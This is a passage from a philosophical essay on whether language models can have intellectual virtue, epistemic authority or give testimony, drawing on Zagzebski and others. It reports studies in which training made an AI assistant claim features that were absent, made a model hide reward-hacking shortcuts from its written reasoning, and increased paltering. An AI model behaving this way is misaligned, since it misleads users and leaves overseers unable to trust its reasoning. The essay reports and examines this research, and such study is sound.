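where *r* is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely ones and denies the two unlikely ones, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is close to 0. If it asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. A model that asserted only what it thought false would also score close to 0, because a liar's claims depend on her beliefs as well. Nor does the index take any account of whether the beliefs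 are accurate.

In the main experiment, an AI assistant advised a customer in an imaginary shop. The customer wanted a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing either way. Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models from Meta before and after training aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

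When a feature was absent, Llama-3-8b claimed it was present in about 12% of cases before this training and 68% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, that share rose from 21% to 85%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model's multiple-choice answers didn't worsen to the same degree, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

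The study used small models that are now old and a narrow reward, and it relied on another AI model to judge what the assistant had claimed. The result still matters for the dilemma because it shows that this kind of indifference comes in degrees and that training can produce it. Before the extra training, the same model correctly reported an absent feature in 62% of cases. If language models were completely indifferent to truth by nature, the training could not have made them more so. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that a claim can depend on a belief without anyone caring about anything. That is true, but then calling a model "indifferent" no longer helps the woman with the medicines predict what kind of answer she will get.

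### What training might instil

Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest how a model might come to have something like intentions. Developers refine a model through a process much like artificial selection, and many philosophers think that selection gives things functions, as it gave the heart the function of pumping blood. Hicks, Humphries and Slater infer that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. But by the same reasoning, if developers select a model for giving true answers, giving true answers is part of its function.

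Developers can reward truth directly only where a program can check the answer, and the usual tests favour guessing, so any truth-directed disposition in a model would probably be uneven. It might be firm for algebra and much weaker for drug interactions.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has attempted something broader. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and the company uses the text in training. Anthropic hopes for good values as well as good behaviour, and compares Claude to a person who has good personal values and is also extremely good at her job. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the document, put honesty under the heading of being "broadly ethical". The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, goes through the honesty provisions. Anthropic wants Claude to be:

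- truthful
- calibrated, so that its confidence fits the evidence
- transparent about itself
- forthright with useful information
- non-deceptive and non-manipulative
- respectful of people's ability to think for themselves

Anthropic's two reasons are that honesty is a core part of human ethics and that people will need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential.

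Some of these provisions closely resemble Zagzebski's virtues. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes passages in which Anthropic says that honesty sometimes takes courage, wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice". In another passage, a person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether anything could have been done. Claude should not necessarily say that nothing could, but it might point out that hindsight brings a clarity that nobody had at the time. The aim is to choose a kind emphasis without creating a false belief.

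Most of the provisions concern what Claude *tells* people, but a person can be honest without loving truth, if she inquires lazily and faithfully reports whatever she thinks. Calibration comes closest to Zagzebski's concern, because matching confidence to the evidence requires attention to the evidence. If the woman asks about her medicines, an honest model will not hide its doubts, but she also needs it to be uncertain where the evidence is weak.

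Anthropic's constitution is good evidence of what the company is aiming at, but it doesn't show that any particular model has the disposition, let alone that the disposition holds up when a user pushes against it. The approach has one advantage over a list of rules, which is that Anthropic explains the reasons behind what it asks for and says it does not intend the constitution as a rigid legal document. A model that had learned those reasons could in principle apply them where no rule fits, which is close to what Ohlhorst was looking for.

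### Acquired excellence and emotion

Even if training gives a model a stable disposition to find and report the truth, that disposition may not be a virtue in Zagzebski's sense. She defines a virtue as a deep and enduring acquired excellence *of a person*, which, taken literally, excludes any model that isn't a person. But she also allowed that other intelligent species might have virtues of their own, so it makes sense to ask whether a model could have a counterpart of a human virtue, and how close the two would be.

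A model's trained dispositions are acquired, as is nearly everything else it can do, because its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) usually start out close to random. Children also learn to be careful through repeated correction. But Zagzebski also thinks that people deserve praise for their virtues. If developers chose the examples, the rewards and when to stop training, most of the praise for the resulting disposition seems to belong to them. One could say the same of parents and a small child, but the child later notices her own carelessness and works on it. A model that helped to choose its own further training to become more accurate would be closer to the child's case.

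The "deep and enduring" condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. A released model is in one way steadier than any person, because its parameters stay the same until its developer changes them. But in the shop experiment, one round of training for customer satisfaction made a fairly truthful assistant claim an absent feature two times out of three. Incentives can corrupt people too, though Zagzebski would say that the virtue was never very deep in someone who gave way that easily.

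The hardest problem is that Zagzebski takes motives to be emotions. If an emotion has to feel like something, a model can have motives only if it is conscious, and nobody has a dependable test for that. If an emotion is instead a state that makes certain things stand out as important and pushes behaviour towards them, a model might have one without feeling anything. Zagzebski's remarks give some support to both views. She allows for unconscious motives in ordinary perception, but the perceiver feels curiosity and doubt at other times, and she describes knowers as conscious.

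So Zagzebski's view of motives doesn't rule models out by definition, but it makes full intellectual virtue depend on whether a model consciously feels anything, which no accuracy test can establish. A model that feels nothing could have at most the part of a motive that directs it towards the truth.

### What would count as evidence

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and it may contain sentences such as "I should check this", which can look like evidence of that steering. If a doctor said the same thing while reading a chart, we would take it as a sign that she cared about being right.

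A training run at Google gives a good reason for caution. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

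This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Written reasoning still has some value as evidence, since even the model trained under that pressure mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end. But reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that the model took none, and training that rewards the appearance of conscientious thought may weaken that evidence further.

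More reasoning doesn't guarantee more care either. When Liang and colleagues told various models to reason before answering, the models produced more empty rhetoric and more *paltering* (using true statements to mislead). An investment assistant palters if it mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out the high risks. The study's human raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

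One might look inside the model instead. The multiple-choice probabilities in the shop experiment do this roughly, though they are still answers to a question. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles gave more direct evidence, since a simple readout of the model's internal activity recovered the truth after its answers had turned false. Both results count against the idea that models have no contact with truth and only produce likely words. They count equally against the hope that representing the truth amounts to loving it, since a crooked accountant can know the true figures very well and still report false ones. A motive adds a connection between having the truth and acting on it, and in both experiments training had damaged that connection.

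A test for something like a motive would therefore measure how well the connection holds under competing pressures. Researchers could ask a model about the same two medicines twice, once neutrally and once with a strong hint that the user hopes to hear "yes". They could misspell a drug's name so that it might refer to either of two products, and see whether the model checks which one the user means or just picks one. They could repeat these tests with no sign that anyone is grading the answer. They could also alter the internal state that carries the truth and see whether the answer changes with it. If the model kept finding and reporting the truth under these conditions, across subjects it was never trained on, it would be natural to say that its answers aim at truth.

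Even perfect results would show only a disposition, not a feeling behind it, as someone who shares Zagzebski's view could object. We also infer other people's feelings from their behaviour, but knowing that they are built like us helps, and we don't have that help with a model. The woman at her screen doesn't need the model to have the feeling, though. She could learn from the results whether it is likely to catch the unusual case, which is most of what she would have hoped to get from its virtue.

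### A person and a model together

It may be a mistake to look for intellectual virtues in the model at all. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that a highly accurate AI system does not deserve the standing of an expert. They are responding to scholars who think it does, and that people would therefore have a duty to rely on its predictions. Drawing on virtue epistemology, they argue that AI systems lack the relation to understanding that an expert needs and do not manifest the required intellectual abilities. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME at the University of Zurich, they include large language models in this and allow AI at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

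They then argue that a person who has successfully *appropriated* an AI system can form a hybrid agent with it. They rely on the theory of distributed cognition, according to which thinking can spread across people and their tools, as when someone works out a calculation on paper. The hybrid can be an expert even though the AI system can't. They conclude that people should have the hybrid in mind when they discuss trust in AI.

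The argument assumes that expertise requires understanding. Someone who only wants correct predictions about tomorrow's weather may not care whether the forecaster understands the atmosphere, and could reasonably reject that assumption. The argument also assumes that accurate AI systems don't understand. In 2024, many of these systems classified a scan or scored a risk without giving reasons. A 2026 language model can explain why two medicines interact, answer follow-up questions and apply the explanation to a third medicine. A teacher would normally accept the same performance from a student as a sign of understanding, so it is now much harder to flatly deny that AI systems understand. Google's finding leaves some room for that denial, because an explanation that reads well may not describe how the model reached its answer. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*,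 doubt that one has to choose between treating AI as a scientific instrument and as an expert, since it may be a new case that is both.

The idea of a hybrid agent depends on what "appropriated" means and on the person contributing something, not on the denial. A pharmacist who uses the same chatbot as the woman, for example, understands how the liver breaks drugs down, knows which kinds of question the model gets wrong, and checks a reference work when an answer seems implausible. The model supplies rare drug interactions that she would never have remembered. Together they may well have an expertise that neither has alone. The woman has no knowledge of pharmacology to contribute, so if the model also lacks understanding, combining the two doesn't produce any.

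The woman asking whether her medicines are safe together can still supply the motive. If she wants the truth and the model usually provides it, the two together seem to meet both parts of Zagzebski's definition. But Zagzebski requires success *because of* the motive, and the woman could easily want the truth sincerely and then believe the first chatbot she opened. Her motive would have to contribute to the success, for instance by leading her to choose a model with a good record on medicines, or to notice that its answer was about a different drug.

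## Epistemic authority, and whether a machine can have it

A woman who picks a chatbot for its good record on medicines is using her own judgment to decide whose judgment to follow. Zagzebski wrote a second book, *Epistemic Authority* (2012), about this kind of choice. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that she wanted to defend believing on authority against the modern assumption that each person is the final authority over herself. She meant this defence for people who prize their autonomy, and she had the Catholic Church in mind far more than any machine.

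### From self-trust to authority

In outline, the argument is:

1. Nobody can avoid trusting her own faculties, and it is rational to trust them.
2. Other people have faculties like hers, so consistency requires her to trust theirs to some extent.
3. She can carefully judge that some people are likelier than she is to be right about a subject.
4. So if she is careful, she will believe what they believe about that subject because they believe it.

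The first step is that everyone ends up trusting her own faculties, because nobody can check whether her eyesight and memory are accurate without relying on them or on some other faculty that would need checking in turn. This trust has three parts, as Anne Baril explains in her review of *Epistemic Authority*. A person believes that her faculties will get her to the truth, treats them as if they will, and feels trusting towards them.

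Zagzebski thinks this self-trust is rational because being rational means doing better what people do naturally, and people naturally remove conflicts among their states of mind. Someone who seems to remember turning off the sprinklers and then hears them come on drops the memory without a thought. But someone who stopped believing in their faculties while still using them every minute would have a conflict they could hardly remove. Zagzebski claims to have shown that self-trust is the more rational response, but not to have refuted the sceptic.

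In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) defines conscientiousness as using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. Because people cannot step outside their own minds to compare a belief with the world, their only ultimate test is whether the belief survives conscientious reflection on everything else they believe, feel and perceive, now and in the future.

The second step depends on treating like cases alike. A person who trusts her own faculties has no good reason to dismiss other people's similar faculties entirely. The mere fact that someone believes something is therefore always a reason to believe it, and a stronger one if he formed the belief conscientiously. The reason may be slight, and other evidence can easily defeat it. Zagzebski compares this attitude to presuming a defendant innocent until proven guilty.

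Zagzebski adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to people who are more likely than oneself to be right. Raz held, roughly, that an authority is legitimate for someone if she will do better at what she already has reason to do by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. Zagzebski offers two versions of this for belief. On the truth version, a source has authority for someone who conscientiously judges that she is more likely to get a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the source believes than by working the matter out herself. On the reflection version, she judges instead that a belief taken from the source is more likely to survive her own conscientious reflection than one she forms on her own.

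Believing on authority has two further features in this theory. The first is content-independence. If the pharmacist had said that the two medicines were *not* safe together, the woman would have had just as much reason to believe that. The second is preemption, meaning that the authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where *p* is the claim in question. Suppose the woman has a friend who takes both medicines without trouble, and she once felt dizzy after taking a similar pair. Once she accepts the pharmacist's answer on authority, neither fact counts towards her belief about whether the two are safe together. Zagzebski points out that these facts can still support other beliefs, such as that she should tell her doctor about the dizziness. Preemption is the most disputed part of the theory, but whether a source is more likely than she is to be right doesn't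 depend on it.

Zagzebski sees no conflict between such deference and governing oneself, because the person chooses the authority by their own conscientious judgment. In the later chapters, she applies the same reasoning to communities, morality and religion.

### Thermometers and navigation devices

The steps above concern people, but Zagzebski writes that her account also "applies to inanimate objects like GPS systems, thermometers, and other instruments". Benjamin McMyler quotes this remark in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014) and describes one of her examples of authority without telling. Someone who can't find a lecture room follows a group she knows is going there. They have told her nothing, but their route shows where they believe the room is, and she takes that belief as authoritative. Zagzebski distinguishes this *authority of belief* from the stronger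 *authority of testimony*, in which a speaker tells someone something and takes on part of the responsibility for that person's belief.

McMyler doubted that the authority of belief is authority at all. Someone who copies a neighbour's gardening techniques isn't obeying the neighbour, who hasn't told her to do anything. For Raz, authority is a power that people exercise through acts such as giving orders, which they generally perform to give others a reason, but nobody holds a belief for that purpose.

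A further difficulty is that a driver may let her GPS device's directions replace her own opinion about which exit to take without submitting to the device as she might to a person entitled to give her orders. McMyler inferred that authority must involve more than replacing someone's reasons, and suggested that the missing element may be responsibility. When a hearer believes a speaker on his authority, she hands him part of the responsibility for her belief, and only an agent can accept it.

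Zagzebski conceded much of this. She agreed that the relation between persons makes human authority stronger than a navigation system's, and that the power to replace someone's reasons is not enough for authority "in its most interesting sense". But she still held that a navigation system can have a weaker kind of authority. If someone knows better than I do how to reach my goal, that person knew it before telling me anything. Telling me cannot be what makes that person better placed, so a device that tells nobody anything can be better placed too.

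Zagzebski did not apply this to language models, but it implies that a model can have authority in the weaker sense, whatever the truth about its motives or consciousness. A thermometer can be an authority on the temperature even though it has no love of truth or any other virtue in her sense. The woman only has to judge conscientiously that, on questions like hers, she is more likely to get the truth by believing the model than by working it out herself, and any virtue this takes has to be hers.

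That standard can be very low. Suppose that from her own reading she would be right about 60% of drug pairs, while the chatbot is right about 85% and the pharmacist about 98%. The chatbot easily does better than she would, but she would hardly be conscientious if she relied on it for that reason alone when she could ask the pharmacist. Zagzebski accepts that authority comes in degrees and that the degrees matter when authorities compete. A careful user would therefore compare the chatbot with the other sources she could consult, not just with herself.

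A chatbot also needs closer examination than a navigation device because it answers every kind of question, rather than just one, in the same fluent prose, and its mistakes can be harder to detect. A driver soon notices when a road isn't there, but someone who takes a bad combination of medicines on a chatbot's advice may never trace the harm to the answer.

Because a chatbot resembles a person, a user is more likely to trust it as she would trust someone who had taken responsibility for the answer, when it warrants at most the trust that suits an instrument. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links deference to AI with people's tendency to see human qualities in it, and notes that they don't usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as authorities in the same sense. The paper allows that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well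 enough what it can and cannot do.

### Whether self-trust extends to a model

Zagzebski's second step relies on people being similar. Another person's senses, memory and reasoning are much like one's own, and she thinks the natural desire for truth behind them is too. A model's dispositions come from its training text and the rewards its developers chose, so someone who trusts herself can withhold default trust from a chatbot without being inconsistent. The argument supports giving some weight to a stranger's belief before knowing anything about him, but it doesn't support doing the same for a model's answer.

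A model can still have authority in the weaker sense. A person trusts a thermometer because, for as long as she can remember, thermometers have agreed with one another and with the ice on the pond. Her trust doesn't depend on the thermometer resembling her. A model can earn trust in the same way, through test results or a long record of answers that people have checked.

In Zagzebski's terms, *theoretical* reasons are facts that anyone can cite, such as a model's accuracy score, while *deliberative* reasons are states of mind that indicate to the person who has them that something is true. Trust in oneself and in others is a deliberative reason. A user starts with a small deliberative reason to believe a stranger but none to believe a model, so the case for believing a model has to begin with theoretical reasons, which the user must then trust herself to assess.

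The best reply is that a model is less alien than this suggests. Its training text consists largely of things people wrote, often because they believed them. If each person's belief gives others some reason to share it, an answer drawn from the writings of millions should give them one too. In believing the chatbot, the woman would be indirectly trusting pharmacologists, doctors and other patients, much as the reader of an encyclopedia trusts its contributors.

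This is partly right. It explains why we should expect a model to be right about matters that many people have written about and mostly got right. But the inheritance depends on training that preserves what those people believed, and training can reward other things, such as customer satisfaction in the imaginary shop. When a fact appears only once in the training text, a model may give an answer that no person has ever believed. We therefore need evidence about the particular model and subject to know whether trust in people carries over to the model.

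He and Yang (2025) instead base default trust on the model's own dispositions, in a proposal that Mizrahi (2025) quotes in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. They call it "Reidian", after Thomas Reid. They hold that a belief based on an artificial statement is justified by default if the statement's source robustly shows an "artificial propensity of veracity" and a similar propensity for cautiousness. Default trust would then rest on a fact about engineering rather than, as in Reid, a fact about human nature, and the user might not need to know that fact.

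He and Yang may be right that a woman who uses such a model without checking it has a justified belief. But Zagzebski's argument is about someone who is asking herself what to believe. That person can't tell by introspection whether her model has the two propensities, so the default is no use to her until she has some evidence that it applies.

### Inner harmony and truth

Baril doubts that self-trust commits anyone even to trusting other *people*. Suppose you trust your faculties because someone will give you a cupcake if you do. The cupcake gives you no reason to trust Joe, even though his faculties are just like yours. Similarly, Baril argues, if you trust yourself because it spares you inner conflict, Joe's likeness to you gives you no reason to trust him unless doing so would spare you conflict too.

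Zagzebski has a partial answer. She holds that nothing would count as a reason for belief unless it were reasonable to trust the connection between the conscientious use of one's faculties and the truth. That is a much deeper role than a cupcake's, and it is hard to see why the connection should hold only for one's own faculties. If Baril is right anyway, the contrast between people and models is smaller, because we would no longer have a default reason to trust a stranger and would need evidence, as we do with a model.

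Baril objects more broadly that harmony among one's states of mind is a poor guide to what it is rational to believe. Someone who believes there is a war and hates that there is one has a belief that conflicts with a desire, but losing either would not make her more rational. People who learn that solid objects are mostly empty space can sensibly go on treating tables as solid. And rejecting a painful truth for peace of mind is a standard example of irrationality, however harmonious the result.

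Four reviewers of the book, Jensen Alex, Valerie Joly Chock, Kyle Mallard and Jonathan Matheson, made a similar point with the case of a father who cannot bring himself to believe that his son has died in a war. He could restore harmony by giving up everything that conflicts with his belief that his son is alive. Zagzebski replied that he would have to keep inventing reasons why the sources he had always trusted, and each new source, were mistaken. He would be trying to keep the belief rather than to find the truth, so he would not be conscientious.

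This is a good answer for the father, because he will keep encountering evidence against his position, but it is less good where contrary evidence may never appear. If a combination of medicines does slow damage without symptoms, the woman could reflect honestly for years and still believe it is safe. A chatbot could also make the father's position easier to maintain. If a model trained to please him produced a new reason whenever he asked, he would no longer have to invent reasons himself, and he might sincerely think he was inquiring.

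The truth version of Zagzebski's thesis therefore seems safer than the reflection version for choosing a chatbot. Beliefs taken from an agreeable model might easily survive a user's reflection because the model has fitted them to what she already thinks. Zagzebski would rightly say that a person who consults an accuracy test still has to reflect on the result, but the test can give her evidence that neither she nor the chatbot supplied.

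### What makes a source an authority

Zagzebski's theses say when someone is justified in taking a source as an authority. They leave some doubt about a chatbot that a user conscientiously judges to be reliable and that in fact is not. Christoph Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, separates several things that "authority" can mean, each relative to a person, a subject, a time and some good such as true belief or understanding:

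- A source is an authority in the *subjective* sense if someone believes it to be in a substantially better position than she is.
- It is a *de facto* authority if it really is in a substantially better position, whatever she believes.
- It is a *recognized* authority if she believes this and is right.
- It is a *functional* authority if she is also right that its better position makes it able to help her reach her own goals, and that it is prepared to do so.

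A fluent but inaccurate chatbot is only a subjective authority for a user who trusts it, and an excellent chatbot that she ignores is only a de facto authority. The woman needs at least a recognized authority. Jäger prefers definitions that require the source to be as good as people think it is, though he admits that no definition will stop people from picking the wrong sources.

Because of the word "substantially", a small advantage is not enough. Jäger says that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. So the same chatbot could be an authority on drug interactions for the woman but not for her pharmacist. An authority also need not be an expert. In an example Jäger takes from Michel Croce, a grandmother who doesn't know much about fish can be an authority for her grandchild on how they breathe. Jäger quotes a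 definition by Alvin Goldman, on which an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the subject than most people do, and a very large number of true beliefs overall. So a model may be an authority for the woman even if it isn't an expert.

Experts can fail to be functional authorities, because laypeople may not understand their vocabulary or the experts may not care to help. Chatbots do well in this respect, since they will rephrase an answer as often as the user likes.

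Authority can also lapse. In an example from Zagzebski's book, a doctor whose advice has always been sane tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, and the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. With a chatbot, the change may be much harder to notice, because a developer can replace the model the user had good experiences with and keep the same name and interface.

Jäger allows that people speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but he thinks the authority of persons is arguably more fundamental, since instruments and theories are products of people's intellectual work. McMyler similarly mentions the possibility that an instrument's authority derives from its designers. This fits a thermometer, whose maker knows what it should read in melting ice and can check, but it fits a language model badly. If a user asks whether two particular medicines are safe together,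 probably nobody at the company that built the model has considered the question, and the pharmacologists whose work went into the training text never vouched for the model. Its developers can vouch for its general accuracy if they have measured it, so whatever authority they can pass on depends on that measurement.

### Artificial authorities

Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Mizrahi summarizes the simple argument Hauswald was responding to: an authority has to know or understand much more about a subject than a novice does, but knowing and understanding require beliefs, and language models have none, so they can't be authorities.

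Hauswald noticed that users nonetheless stand to models much as novices stand to experts. For example, a layperson may have to choose between two AI systems that disagree about a subject she doesn't understand, just as she may have to choose between two doctors. He saw three ways to deal with this: deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. He chose the third. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as strong enough indicators of truth to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the facts.

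In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis on how philosophers should treat AI systems, Bell (2026) objects that this account is too broad. A tree's rings strongly indicate its age, so they would count as an epistemic authority. Bell finds this clearly unacceptable because it reduces authority to mere reliability.

Someone who already accepts thermometers as authorities, as Zagzebski does, has less reason to be shocked. Hauswald could also distinguish the tree from the thermometer. A person who counts tree rings works out the age herself from evidence, while a thermometer gives her the temperature as a number and a chatbot gives her an answer in a sentence. Reserving "authority" for sources that supply the answer itself would exclude the tree and keep the chatbot, though authority in this sense would still involve much less than a doctor's does.

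Bell's other, more practical objection is that even if the new definition is right, it doesn't help anyone decide which of two chatbots to believe. Bell proposes reasoning about a model as if it were a human informant, except where a difference between the two affects the question. People choose between human experts by looking at their track records, their possible biases and whether other experts agree with them, and Bell thinks the same evidence can guide a choice between AI systems. Agreement probably deserves less weight among AI systems than among doctors, because two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

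Mizrahi rejects artificial authorities altogether and offers two arguments. If language models are "bullshit machines", indifferent to truth, they don't deserve the epistemic respect due to an authority. They also don't deserve it if they cannot take responsibility for their outputs and be held accountable for them.

Hauswald replied in the same journal, the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*, in early 2026 with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" The question is fair, because a thermometer is reliable without caring about anything, and a model might be too. If so, the bullshit argument doesn't count against the weaker kind of authority.

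Mizrahi's argument from accountability is better, but it supports a narrower conclusion. McMyler and Zagzebski had already agreed that trust between persons gives human authority something that instruments lack. If "epistemic respect" means the attitude owed to someone who answers for what she says, Mizrahi is right to withhold it from a model that cannot answer for anything. Hauswald's definition concerns whether the outputs are good enough to believe, so a user can consistently accept both conclusions.

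Accountability has some bearing on reliability. A pharmacist who could lose her licence over a careless answer has a strong incentive to check, and her customers know it. The woman has no such assurance about the chatbot itself, although the company that runs it may worry about its reputation or a lawsuit. She therefore has reason to ask for more direct evidence of the model's accuracy, and strong enough evidence would make up for the missing assurance.

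### The comparison with experts

In a related dispute in 2026, Boisseau argued that people should not compare AI with human experts at all. Majszak and Sartori answered that the comparison is meant to show that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and they conclude that Boisseau's objections to the comparison fail.

Their clarification helps because the two claims need different support. The grandmother's authority about fish did not depend on expertise, and neither does the weak authority that *Experts or Authorities?* allows AI systems. Showing that a model lacks an expert's understanding or training therefore does not by itself show that the woman shouldn't trust its answers about her medicines.

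The alternative is to regard AI as a scientific instrument, but that category is changing too. Žliobaitė (2026) points out in *AI in Science* that instruments which learn from data now make inferences that scientists used to make. This blurs the line between instruments and agents, and Žliobaitė thinks we can accept this without attributing agency to AI systems in any strong sense.

Whether people compare a source to an instrument or to an expert affects how they would check it. They test an instrument by measuring its errors under known conditions. They can also ask an expert to explain and to answer objections. The woman could check a language model both ways, by looking up how often it is right about drug interactions and by asking it how it knows and what would make the combination dangerous. But a bad explanation can impress a layperson, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced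 its answer. If the error rate and the explanation support different conclusions about whether to trust the answer, she should give more weight to the error rate, provided that somebody has measured it on questions like hers.

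## Is a model's answer testimony?

A customer who hears from a pharmacist that two medicines are safe together can believe the pharmacist. If she reads the same sentence in a chatbot's answer, there may be nobody to believe, only a sentence that is probably true. This affects what she may take for granted, because anti-reductionists say that people may believe testimony unless they have a defeater, but they don't say this about everything on a screen.

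### Assurance, information and instruments

On the most demanding account, testimony is an assurance. Richard Moran defends this view in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, where he distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. Someone who overhears a pharmacist muttering that two drugs are safe to take together has evidence of what the pharmacist thinks. If the pharmacist tells them so directly, they also have the pharmacist's word, because a speaker who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth. Moran thinks this gives the hearer a different kind of reason for belief than ordinary evidence does.

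Zagzebski takes a similar view in her own chapter on testimony, where she calls telling "a two-way street". In that passage, which McMyler quotes, the speaker asks for trust and in return takes on the burden of believing conscientiously, for the hearer as well as for herself. The hearer can then pass some of the questions she gets on to the speaker. If the woman's sister asks her how she knows the medicines are safe together, the woman can say that the pharmacist told her, and the pharmacist should then explain.

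If only agents can share responsibility for a belief, as McMyler holds, a chatbot's answer is not testimony in this sense. The woman can't pass the sister's question on to the chatbot, so she has to defend her belief herself, perhaps by citing a test of the model.

Jennifer Lackey's account sets fewer requirements for the speaker. Ori Freiman quotes her definition in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024). Roughly, a person testifies that something is so if she performs an act of communication and either she reasonably intends its content to convey that information or others reasonably take it to. A private diary can therefore be testimony for a historian, even if its writer meant nobody to read it. The woman reasonably takes the chatbot's sentence to convey that her medicines are safe together, so the sentence seems to qualify as testimony.

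Lackey nevertheless restricts testimony to persons, who, unlike other sources, have all sorts of intentions, desires and motives. This restriction fits awkwardly with her definition of testimony, which can ignore what the speaker intended, although a diarist's motives may still affect what she writes. Someone who accepts the restriction can still use the rest of Lackey's theory, which says that a hearer's knowledge requires a reliable statement but doesn't require the speaker to know that it is true.

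The woman may instead be reading an instrument. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, sets out Ernest Sosa's two conditions for a justified belief based on an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as having seen it work repeatedly or heard from others that it works. Sanford Goldberg distinguishes speakers from instruments by whether we can assess them as rational or responsible. If a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program.

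So the chatbot would have to be reliable about drug interactions, and the woman would need some basis for thinking so. Freiman objects that theories of instruments suit clocks and thermometers, which don't produce sentences, and leave out the content of a chatbot's output. That content matters because the same model may be excellent on common drugs and poor on rare ones. But Sosa's condition can allow for this if "the situation" includes the user's question.

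Freiman and Boaz Miller also objected to Sosa that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Even an atomic clock departs slightly from the ideal second. Iizuka answers that someone who looks at a clock showing 1:55:06 normally concludes only that it is about 1:55, and the clock is reliable enough for that. Similarly, the woman might conclude from "these are safe together" only that the two medicines have no well-known interaction.

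### Presuming a speaker sincere

A hearer who relies on someone's word needs the speaker to be sincere as well as accurate. Zagzebski argues that she may presume sincerity, and Baril sets out the argument:

1. I naturally say what I believe to be true, and do otherwise only for a special reason.
2. Other people are basically like me in their natural dispositions.
3. So I have some reason to think that they too say what they believe, unless they have a special reason not to.

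Other evidence can outweigh the reason, as when the speaker is selling something. The argument has the same form as Zagzebski's argument for trusting other people's faculties, and it depends just as heavily on likeness. In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, Zagzebski (2013) says that people discover the likeness by using their own faculties. The woman discovers that a chatbot writes sentences like hers, but not that it writes them for the reasons she would.

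The idea of a "special reason" doesn't carry over well either. A shopkeeper who lies about a product departs from how he usually talks, but in the imaginary shop experiment, training led the assistant to routinely make false claims about missing features.

Even if a model inherits the sincerity of the people who wrote its training text, as it may inherit their knowledge, that sincerity doesn't settle whether its answers are true. The philosopher Richard Foley argued that since I got most of my beliefs from other people, I cannot be reliable unless they are. Zagzebski replies that this doesn't follow even if 90% of my beliefs came from one group, because the group might have passed on a better selection of beliefs than it held. A group could equally pass on a worse selection, however sincere its members are.

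*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of what people say more consistently than who said it, the exact words, or the evidence that later counted against it. If so, a model might absorb hundreds of remarks that two medicines go well together and lose the one warning that corrected them.

Models can be sincere in a thinner sense, which is the match between beliefs and claims that the shop study measured. But such a measurement is evidence about only one model under certain conditions, so it doesn't support a presumption about models in general.

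Zagzebski's paper also describes the *weak epistemic egoist*, who gives other people's beliefs no weight until she has evidence that they are reliable, but thinks that she is then rationally required to take them into account. Zagzebski rejects this attitude towards people, to whom she thinks we owe more, but it seems right here because the woman doesn't owe a chatbot more. If good tests show that the chatbot is usually right about medicines, however, ignoring it would mean caring more about relying on herself than about getting the truth.

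### Whether a chatbot can assert

To tell someone something, a speaker normally has to *assert* it, or put it forward as true. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think that chatbots do this. First, developers refine chatbots to be informative, and people would not use them as they do if they weren't. Second, researchers worry when a chatbot invents a court case in answer to a legal question but not when it invents one for a short story, which suggests that only the first output presents something as fact. Third, chatbots can behave like people who assert things: they can defend a claim, explain it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it when someone shows that it has no support.

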